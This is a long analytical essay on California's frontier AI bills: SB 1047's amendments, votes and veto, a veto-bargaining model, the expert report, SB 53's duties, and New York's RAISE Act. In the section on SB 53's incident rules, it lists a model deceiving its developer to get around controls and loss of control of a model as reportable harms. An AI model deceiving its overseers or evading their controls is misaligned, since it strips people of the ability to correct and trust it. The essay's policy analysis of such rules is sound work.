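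The change replaced "reasonable assurance", an unfamiliar standard, with "reasonable care", which courts have applied for centuries. Brookings thought this probably meant less rigour on safety and more legal certainty. "Reasonable assurance" would have required a developer to show grounds for confidence in the result, whereas a developer can take reasonable care and still produce a dangerous model. The final bill kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so careful procedures alone would not always have been enough.

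Under SB 1047's February text, the attorney general could win fines without showing harm, but could get an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The August text reversed this, requiring harm or an imminent threat for fines but not for injunctions. The attorney general could no longer seek a fine for careless preparation alone, but could more easily ask a court to stop it before anyone was hurt.

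Some amendments made the bill stricter. The June committee closed a gap that would have let a company avoid most of its duties by copying its own model to other hardware and calling the copy a derivative. It also replaced an instruction to "refrain from" releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition. Amendments also made audits compulsory instead of optional, although the August version no longer required an auditor's certificate before release.

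### The votes

The bill passed three Senate committees without a vote against and the full Senate by 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Opposition grew in the Assembly, where the committee votes were 8–0 in June, 9–1 in July and 11–3 in August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

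Opposition in the Senate rose from one vote to nine even as the bill became mostly milder. The amendments did not win over the remaining opponents, who by August had heard months of lobbying and public argument. Senators had faced little of either in the spring. In the Assembly, the bill received 48 votes, six short of the 54 needed to override a veto. Most of the bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed with enough votes for an override.

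### The arguments over its merits

The most persistent dispute was over open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled, and made them liable for what strangers did with those models. The June and August amendments addressed the first complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

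The second was harder to answer, because before publishing a model's weights, a developer still had to consider whether others could modify the model to cause critical harm. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's report that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens begins to change a model's behaviour, and leaked specifications that put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe under any amount of fine-tuning up to the bill's threshold.

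thezvi, a blogger who supported the bill, replied that nobody can enforce rules on the users of a model once its weights are public, so the developer has to prevent the harm before release. If some future model really could help people kill thousands, that is a good reason not to publish it. But the bill might also have discouraged companies from publishing models that were probably safe, because they couldn't rule out every modification. That would have had a real cost, since open models let independent researchers look for faults that the developer has missed.

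The argument that the bill would hurt start-ups was weaker. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that it favoured large incumbents and anyone building on their models over new companies training their own. The Assembly committee noted that the duties applied only above $100 million in computing costs, and the later $10 million minimum for fine-tuning protected companies that adapted existing models. Wiener, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, said the bill concerned "incredibly large and powerful models" that did not yet exist. The bill could still have hurt a start-up indirectly if it led the developer of a free open-weight model the start-up relied on to withhold the next version.

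The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers could face heavy penalties for failing to foresee other people's crimes. Negligence law already applied to developers, though, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cited the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 added substantially to existing law, so supporters could not fairly call it a restatement. It created specific duties, fines and a public enforcer, voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and directed courts to disregard company structures set up unreasonably to avoid liability. The final version made developers' legal risk easier to estimate by limiting fines to a share of computing costs and dropping perjury.

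The bill's burdens would be hard to justify if the danger were imaginary, and the direct evidence for it in 2024 was thin. The Assembly committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and conceded that models trained with 10^26 operations might be completely harmless. It based its case largely on expert opinion, including a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Their agreement is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is or at what level of computing power to expect one.

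Opponents wanted the state to regulate dangerous uses of AI instead of the technology itself. That works well for a model that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, where the developer and the user both know its purpose, but less well for a general model, because someone can use the same system for customer service or to plan a cyberattack without retraining it. Supporters argued that if the state waited for a disaster as evidence, it would act too late to prevent it. This argument is more convincing for the testing and reporting duties, which would have produced some of the missing evidence, than for a ban on release, which could keep a useful model off the market if the risk were misjudged.

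Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to write companies' existing promises into law, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If large companies were already doing the tests, the bill would add little cost but also little safety. The strongest answer to that objection came from current and former OpenAI employees, whose open letter of June 2024 warned that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. A company can drop a voluntary test when a rival is about to release a better model, but under SB 1047 it would have had to explain the omission to an auditor.

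## The veto of September 2024 and the expert report that followed

Newsom accepted much of the case for SB 1047 even as he vetoed it. Newsom (2024) wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, "Safety protocols must be adopted". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the view that a state has no role in regulating risks to national security. He thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

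### What Newsom objected to

Newsom objected mainly that the bill picked out models by their cost and computing power, when regulators could look at a system's actual risks instead. SB 1047 used both criteria in sequence. Cost and computing power decided who had to test a model, and the developer's assessment of critical harm then decided whether it could release the model.

Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The worry is reasonable, since a model trained only on biological data might help a weapon-maker after far fewer than 10^26 operations. But it is a reason to add some small models to the law, not to leave out the large ones. As thezvi pointed out, Newsom had warned only weeks earlier that the bill could have a "chilling effect". Extending it to cheaper models would have made any such effect worse, so it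 seems unlikely that he would have signed a broader bill.

His next objection was that the bill ignored how people use a model. It would have covered a very large model that answers customers' questions but not a small one that helps run an electrical grid. His preference for regulating uses was at least consistent with the bills he signed. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he had approved 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days, many on particular uses such as election deepfakes and health insurers' decisions. But he was wrong to say that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill put duties on the developer and the cloud operator, not on a shop that used a covered model to answer customers.

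Newsom said he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define this nonstandard term, but presumably meant a forecast, based on measured trends, of what models will be able to do and when. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Expert help with drafting is not a forecast, though, and Newsom was right that the evidence was thin. However, any forecast of an unprecedented harm will be uncertain, so a state that insists on a firm one may never act.

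Finally, Newsom wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology. The bill went some way towards this by letting a state agency change its compute threshold and having companies write their own safety protocols, though Newsom mentioned neither provision.

Newsom's veto message also did not mention the annual audits, the full shutdown requirement, incident reporting, whistleblower protection or CalCompute. Legislators who wanted to write a bill he would sign could not tell from the message which of these provisions he objected to.

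### The pressure from both sides

On 15 August 2024, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill, before the full Assembly had voted on it. Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this intervention in state legislation "admittedly unusual". The signatories included Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley. In their letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they argued that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also issued a statement against the bill. Four days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another signatory, wrote to the Speaker of the state Assembly.

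The same month, the technology trade association NetChoice published a coalition of opponents' *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). The signatories acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but said the changes could not fix its basic fault, that "it regulates model development instead of misuse".

Newsom's objection about use closely resembles the coalition's, and his demand for empirical evidence resembles Lofgren's. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said her letters had already called for a framework "based on empirical data". The resemblance doesn't prove that either letter persuaded him, since many opponents were making the same points. He did not adopt Lofgren's other main argument, that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

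The bill's supporters included its three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered the members of Congress in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*, writing that it was surprising that legislators "mired in gridlock" on AI should obstruct a state that was making progress. Wiener's office also cited polls showing overwhelming public support for the bill, although few voters can have known its details.

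After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had asked for it. MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group urged them to enact nationally the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported. Its leading demand was whistleblower protection.

thezvi did not believe the reasons in the veto message and suggested three others: Newsom feared for the industry, lobbyists had got to him, or he was thinking of a run for president. The weaknesses in the message do suggest that it left something out, but they can't show which of these it was. Wiener had a more practical complaint. The governor's office, he said, had offered none of this criticism while there was still time to change the bill.

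### Why a governor might veto a bill he could accept

A governor who stays silent on a bill and then vetoes it may be negotiating, which political scientists call veto bargaining. The standard account is Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), which studies American presidents after the Second World War. Cameron argues that a veto can change a bill as well as block it, because Congress often adds concessions and passes the bill again. This can happen because legislators don't know exactly how much a president will accept.

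In a simple version of the argument, every possible law is a point on a line. Current law is at 0, and higher numbers mean stricter regulation. The governor's ideal law is at g, and he judges any bill by its distance from that point. A veto keeps the law at 0, a distance of g from his ideal, so he will sign any bill up to 2g. The table shows how far each outcome would be from two different governors' ideals.

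| Outcome | Distance for a governor with g = 2 | Distance for a governor with g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No new law (0) | 2 | 4 |
| Bill at 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Bill at 8 | 6 | 4 |

If a governor signs any bill that is no worse for him than current law, the governor with g = 4 signs a bill at 8. The governor with g = 2 vetoes that bill but would sign one at 4.

Suppose that legislators want the strictest law they can get and are choosing between a bill at 8 and a bill at 4. They think there is a 60% chance that their governor has g = 4. If they have only one attempt, they pass the bill at 8, because it gives them an average of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, more than the 4 they would be sure to get from the other bill.

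The legislators might instead get a second attempt. If governors always sign bills they can accept, the legislators can infer from a veto that g = 2, and they send a bill at 4. But a governor with g = 4 can anticipate this and veto the bill at 8 to get one at 4, which is exactly what he wants.

A governor with g = 4 can't bluff every time, or the legislators would learn nothing from a veto and would pass 8 again. Suppose he bluffs half the time. Of 100 governors, 60 have g = 4 and 30 of those veto the bill, as do all 40 with g = 2. So 30 of the 70 vetoes, about 43%, are bluffs. A second bill at 8 would now give the legislators an average of only 3.4, so they offer 4 and the bluff succeeds. Bluffing stops working if governors with g = 4 do it more than two-thirds of the time.

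The legislators still gain on average by starting with the strict bill. In those 100 cases they get 8 thirty times and 4 seventy times, an average of 5.2. But after a veto they get only the 4 they could have had at the start, and they get it later, so in this model a vetoed bill gains its supporters nothing. If SB 1047 did help produce a stronger law later, it must have done so in ways the model leaves out, such as by changing what the public or the governor wanted.

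Bluffing is also riskier than the example suggests, because a vetoed bill may never come back. A governor with g = 4 risks nothing by vetoing a bill at 8, which is no better for him than current law. But if he signs a bill at 6, the law will be 2 away from his ideal. If he vetoes it, the law will be 4 away if no replacement passes and 0 away if a bill at 4 does, so a veto makes sense only if he thinks that replacement is more likely than not.

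Research on governors suggests that this risk is real. In *The Power of American Governors* (2012), Thad Kousser and Justin Phillips find that governors do better in negotiations over budgets than over other policies. A state has to have a budget, but legislators can decline to pass a new policy, so a governor who vetoes a bill can't make them send him a better one. Newsom gave Wiener some reason to try again by promising, on the day of the veto, to keep working with the Legislature on the subject in its next session.

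Newsom may have found SB 1047 unacceptable, or he may have been willing to sign it but expected a milder bill. His veto message is consistent with either explanation. The model also fits the case imperfectly because it has only one dimension, while Newsom complained both that the bill covered too few models and that it was too strict with those it covered. It also treats the governor's position, g, as fixed, although a governor's views can change with events, as Newsom's did in 2026.

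### The working group

Newsom announced the expert group on the day of the veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Newsom asked them to help develop workable guardrails and to focus on the trajectory analysis he had found missing from the bill.

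The three became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In their December *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), they promised a draft in early 2025 and a final report by the summer for both the governor and the Legislature. The draft came out on 18 March 2025. Its outside reviewers included Bengio, one of SB 1047's best-known supporters. More than 60 individuals and organisations sent comments. Staff of the Institute for Law & AI, for example, wrote about liability and insurance in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025).

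The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* followed on 17 June 2025. Its lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie. The report took no position on any particular bill.

The expert group also produced little trajectory analysis. It reported that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and that experts disagreed over whether abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. It made no forecast of its own, but argued for broadening what counts as evidence to include simulations, theory and comparisons with other industries. It noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Tobacco and oil companies had known for years that their products were dangerous while publicly casting doubt on those dangers, and the group took this as a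 reason to make AI developers disclose what they know.

This argument undercut Newsom's objection. If reasoning about harms that have not yet happened can justify a law, then SB 1047 rested on an acceptable kind of evidence, even if there was not much of it. More evidence was available by June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues cited a result in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and noted that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of this evidence came from the companies themselves, so it also supported the group's call for independent checks.

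### Where the experts agreed with SB 1047

The group's central recommendation was that developers publicly disclose more about where they get their training data, how they manage risks, how they protect model weights, how they test models before release and how customers use them. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about reducing risks and 15% for transparency about the effects of models in use. SB 1047 would have covered safety, security and testing by making companies publish their protocols, but the group went further on training data and customers' use.

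For outside checks, SB 1047 relied on annual audits, while the report by Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on independent researchers. The report proposed a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for public-interest research, because companies can ban researchers under their terms of service for looking for flaws. It was favorable to third-party auditing in general but did not say that the law should require an annual audit. An outside researcher can show that a released model gives dangerous answers, but only someone with access to internal records can show that the company skipped its own tests.

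The experts' recommendations on whistleblowers were more tentative than the provisions of SB 1047, which would have protected contractors and covered good-faith warnings about risks even when no law had been broken. The experts asked whether protection should extend to contractors, which would cost companies more, and suggested that policymakers consider protecting such warnings.

The expert group favoured compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It wanted a short list of reportable harms at first, because regulators in other fields had sometimes received too many trivial reports. The group was thinking mainly of harm that appears after a model's release. SB 1047 had no channel for users, but its reporting duty also covered dangerous events that had not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights.

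The group's advice on thresholds partly supported each side. It agreed with Newsom that training compute alone is a poor measure of risk, but said compute could still serve as a first filter. It also warned that nobody can measure a model's effects in use until after deployment. This is a serious problem for the approach in Newsom's message, because a law that applies only once a model is in risky use cannot require precautions before training. The group listed comments in favour of regulating particular applications as outside its scope, so it never developed the alternative that Newsom had seemed to prefer.

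The expert report's eight principles did not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing dangerous models or its duties for cloud operators, which were among the bill's strictest parts. The experts did not argue against these measures, but anyone who wanted to revive them could not claim the report's support.

### New basis or political cover

When Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the new law built on the report he had called for. Before the signing, *What They Are Saying*, a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, had said that SB 53 enacted the expert group's recommendations, though it acknowledged that the report endorsed no specific legislation. Both men had reason to tie the bill to the report whether or not the claim was true. Newsom had to explain why he could sign a frontier AI law after vetoing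 one, and Wiener wanted Newsom's signature.

There is good evidence that the report served partly as political cover. Before the group existed, Newsom had already written that safety protocols must be adopted, so its members cannot have persuaded him of that. SB 1047 included published safety plans, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and his veto message objected to none of them. The later laws also ignored some of the group's advice. The group had recommended against using compute alone or generic measures of a company's size, but the laws combined a compute threshold with a revenue test. SB 53 also brought back CalCompute, although the group had treated public funding for AI research as outside its scope.

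But the report was more than a pretext. If the group had wanted only to help Newsom, it would probably have given him the trajectory analysis he had asked for, or at least claimed to. Instead, it told him that the state did not need to wait for observed harm. It also had evidence that did not exist in September 2024. Because Li had opposed SB 1047, her support for disclosure and independent checks could reassure people who had shared her doubts.

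The two readings are compatible. In the bargaining model, legislators learn from a veto that they asked for too much, but not how much to ask for next time. A respected panel can indicate what would be acceptable without the governor having to state his terms. The report could have done this for Newsom and Wiener even if it changed neither man's mind about the risks.

Newsom also had a new political reason to sign an AI law by the summer of 2025. President Trump was backing a spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Newsom released the report as a rebuke to him, in an announcement titled *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Newsom might have signed a milder version of SB 1047 that year even without the report. If the experts did change the law, their influence is most likely to show in details that SB 1047 lacked, such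 as incident reports from users and legal protection for outside researchers.

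## SB 53, the narrower law California passed in 2025

SB 53 lets the public report dangerous AI incidents to the state, as the expert group had proposed, but gives outside researchers none of the legal protection the group wanted for them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). For part of the summer, the bill had been considerably stricter than the version he signed.

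### From one sentence to a transparency bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 as a placeholder. The first text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), was a single sentence declaring an intention to legislate on frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI, perhaps drawing on the expert group's findings. By April the bill covered CalCompute and whistleblower protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Both came from SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted that some safety advocates were disappointed that Wiener had left out reporting and audits. The Senate passed this modest bill by 37 votes to none on 28 May.

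On 8 July, three weeks after the expert report, Senator Scott Wiener greatly expanded SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, the name SB 1047 had used, and a report on each new model. They would also have to tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented these duties as promises the companies had already made voluntarily. On social media he stressed a difference from SB 1047: "No liability". Developers could be fined for failing to publish or report, but the bill would not make them pay for harm their models caused.

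The July text did not require outside audits. *SB 53*, by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called this arguably the most significant difference from New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener agreed to add audits. In *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, the committee's analyst, Bennett (2025), explained that yearly audits would start in 2030 to give auditing firms time to develop. SB 1047 would have started them in 2026. The committee also wanted each developer to disclose whether it could shut down its models, though the bill would not require developers to be able to do so.

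The audit requirement stayed in SB 53 for about seven weeks. Legislators added it on 17 July, and Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still listed it among the bill's requirements on 26 August. Legislators amended the bill on 2 and 5 September, and had removed the requirement by the end of that week. The table shows the main changes made that summer.

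| | 8 July | 17 July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same, with revenue above $100 million | The same, with revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut down models | No disclosure | Developer discloses whether it has it | No disclosure |
| Risks from a company's internal use | Public assessments | Public assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
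| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum fine | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change which companies are covered | Attorney general | Attorney general | Legislature, after advice from a state department |

One change between July and September made the bill stricter by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counted as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50. But the definition became narrower for cyberattacks. The July version included attacks that a model helped a person carry out, whereas the final text covers only attacks that a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model's advice to cause $2 billion of damage by hacking, that would have counted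 in July but apparently does not under the law.

### Who asked for the cuts

The committee's September analysis attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns". At the hearing on 11 September, Adam Billen of Encode, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Wiener also mentioned working with the administration.

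Neither man said who had asked for which change. When Wiener listed the amendments, he mentioned the higher revenue threshold and the lower fine, but not the loss of audits or of protection for contractors. The testimony is good evidence that Newsom's staff helped shape the bill before it passed. It does not show that they insisted on removing the audits, since companies or other legislators could also have requested that change.

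The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 1047 had received 48 votes in the Assembly and 30 in the final Senate vote. Both SB 53 totals were large enough to override a veto, though by then nobody expected to need an override.

### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training and 3 × 10^25 on refining the model exceeds the threshold.

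The company imagined earlier, which trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would be a frontier developer from the day training started. Its duties would depend on its revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of its affiliates. If that revenue was $400 million, the company would have to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. At $600 million, it would be a large frontier developer and have many more duties to the state and the public.

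A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, SB 53's name for a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including these:

- how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- what it does to reduce the risks
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it responds to critical safety incidents
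- how it manages risks from using its own models internally

The law sets no minimum standard for any of the items a company's framework must cover. A company could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it uses none. But it must follow whatever it has written. It must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

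When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The July version of the bill would also have made developers disclose how much access the evaluators had before release and what restrictions the company had placed on them. Without those details, a reader can't easily distinguish a thorough outside test from a superficial one. If a model posed a catastrophic risk, the July version would have made the developer explain why it was releasing the model anyway.

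The law also covers models that a company uses but has not released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries matter because the public reports cover only released models, and a company may rely on a powerful model for months before releasing it. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot check them.

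### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. Under SB 53, there are four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
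- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these, deception, can happen before anyone suffers harm. If thieves copy a model's weights but haven't yet hurt anyone with them, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. This limit became important after the AI break-ins of 2026. The shorter deadline doesn't fill the gap. It requires a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but an event must meet one of the four definitions to count as a critical safety incident.

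The whistleblower rules protect employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection also covers warnings about the developer's smaller models.

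SB 53's whistleblower protections are fairly strong for people who qualify. Once an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

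SB 53's whistleblower protections cover far fewer people than SB 1047's would have. They do not cover an engineer on a product team who happens to discover a danger, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of illegal conduct. They also exclude contractors, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as protected. The committee's staff pointed out that this leaves out auditors and the red-teamers companies hire to find a model's faults by attacking it.

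The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Under SB 1047, the company in the example could have faced up to $15 million for a first violation. But the final version of SB 1047 allowed fines only after harm or when a threat was imminent, while SB 53 allows them whenever a large developer breaks its own framework or fails to report.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. Before the September changes, the state's Department of Justice expected enforcement to require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

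### How SB 53 answered the veto message

Newsom had objected in 2024 to a law that selected models by computing power and cost. SB 53 kept the computing threshold but replaced the model's cost with the company's revenue, which is an even weaker indicator of how dangerous a model is. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups criticized this change, citing the expert report's warning against thresholds based on company size and its example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. On this point the opponents were closer to the experts than Wiener, the bill's author, was. But their remedy would have extended the main duties to smaller companies, and Wiener had reason to expect complaints from start-ups if he accepted it.

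Newsom had also warned in his veto message that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. SB 53 does almost nothing about them. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". The September amendments moved the bill further from Newsom's stated position by excluding models below the computing threshold from the main duties.

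SB 53 sidesteps Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model. It applies whether a model answers customers' questions or helps run an electrical grid. Developers must state each model's intended uses, but nothing else in the law depends on those uses. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 imposes no standard of care on developers, so Newsom could less easily accuse it of applying "stringent standards" to harmless functions.

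Wiener formally met Newsom's objection about evidence. The Legislature cited the governor's expert report in SB 53's findings, and incident reports should give the state better data than it had in 2024. Newsom would have found it hard to reject a bill for relying on experts he had chosen, even though their report contained little of the trajectory analysis he had demanded.

Newsom wanted a law that keeps pace with technology, but SB 53 is in one respect less adaptable than the bill he vetoed. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation, and the July version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology sends the Legislature recommendations each year from 2027, and legislators have to pass another bill to act on them.

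He had also written that consequences for bad actors must be severe. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and the committee's staff called the penalties "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

### Whether this was veto bargaining

SB 53 broadly fits the bargaining model, in which legislators respond to a veto with a milder bill and the governor signs it. But after the veto, Wiener started with two popular provisions, asked for much more once the experts had reported, and gave some of it up in September. This looks like a search for the strictest bill that Newsom would accept. The administration also negotiated before the final votes, whereas Wiener had complained in 2024 that it had not shared its criticisms. Direct talks let him learn the governor's terms without risking a second veto.

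The concessions do not closely match the veto message. SB 53 kept the disputed computing threshold but dropped audits, larger fines and protection for contractors, none of which the message had criticised. Perhaps Newsom cared more about the overall burden on companies than about the design faults he described. Opponents in the Legislature and the industry may also have won some of these cuts without his help. His signature doesn't show whether he found SB 1047 unacceptable in 2024 or was holding out for a milder bill, because he would have signed SB 53 in either case.

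### First step or weakened bill

In a release, Newsom's office presented SB 53 as the country's first law on frontier AI safety (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Wiener described it to the committee as "very light touch" but effective. Billen argued in support of the bill that companies had already promised to test their models and disclose the results, but no other legislation held them to it. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

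Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its letter of support that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures. It preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic probably gave up little by supporting the bill, since it said it already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models. Its argument still has force, because a company that quietly drops a safety test from its framework now risks a fine, and one that drops it openly must explain why. But each company writes its own framework, so it can legally lower its standards if it is willing to face criticism.

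The business groups that still opposed the bill objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, and said that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. These complaints are weak, because the fine depends on the severity of the violation and a developer can amend its report later. Their concern about security was stronger, because the Office of Emergency Services will hold summaries of the dangers of unreleased models, which hackers and foreign governments would like to see. The law tells the office to take "all necessary precautions" but leaves it to decide what those are.

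Other critics thought the bill too weak. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, published in the San Francisco Public Press, that lobbying by the technology industry had led California to trade away safety and liability provisions. SB 53 does omit such provisions that were in SB 1047. It doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model, require reasonable care, or require developers to be able to shut their models down. It also doesn't shield developers from lawsuits, because its duties add to those in existing law. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, and might use the company's published framework to show what precautions it considered necessary.

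In December 2025, Winshell argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. Safety researchers on a company's staff did gain real protection, so "illusion" is too strong for them, but it is fair enough for contractors. The cut to contractors' protection also made the loss of audits more serious. An auditor would have checked each year whether a company was following its own framework, and a contractor might have reported that it wasn't. Without either, the attorney general has to rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose and on a small group of employees who are willing to report their employer.

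## New York's RAISE Act and its rewriting on California's model

New York's Legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of dangerous models. Governor Hochul then insisted on replacing nearly all of its text with SB 53's.

### What the bill took from SB 1047

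The bill's main author was Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member with a master's degree in computer science. Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. Bores gave the leading AI companies a first draft in about October 2024, by his account in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September, so Bores may have started writing before then.

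"We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047," he said in an interview reprinted in Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, adding that some of the criticism had been in good faith. In March 2025 he told Pluribus News that his bill was "simplified and streamlined" but addressed the same problem as SB 1047.

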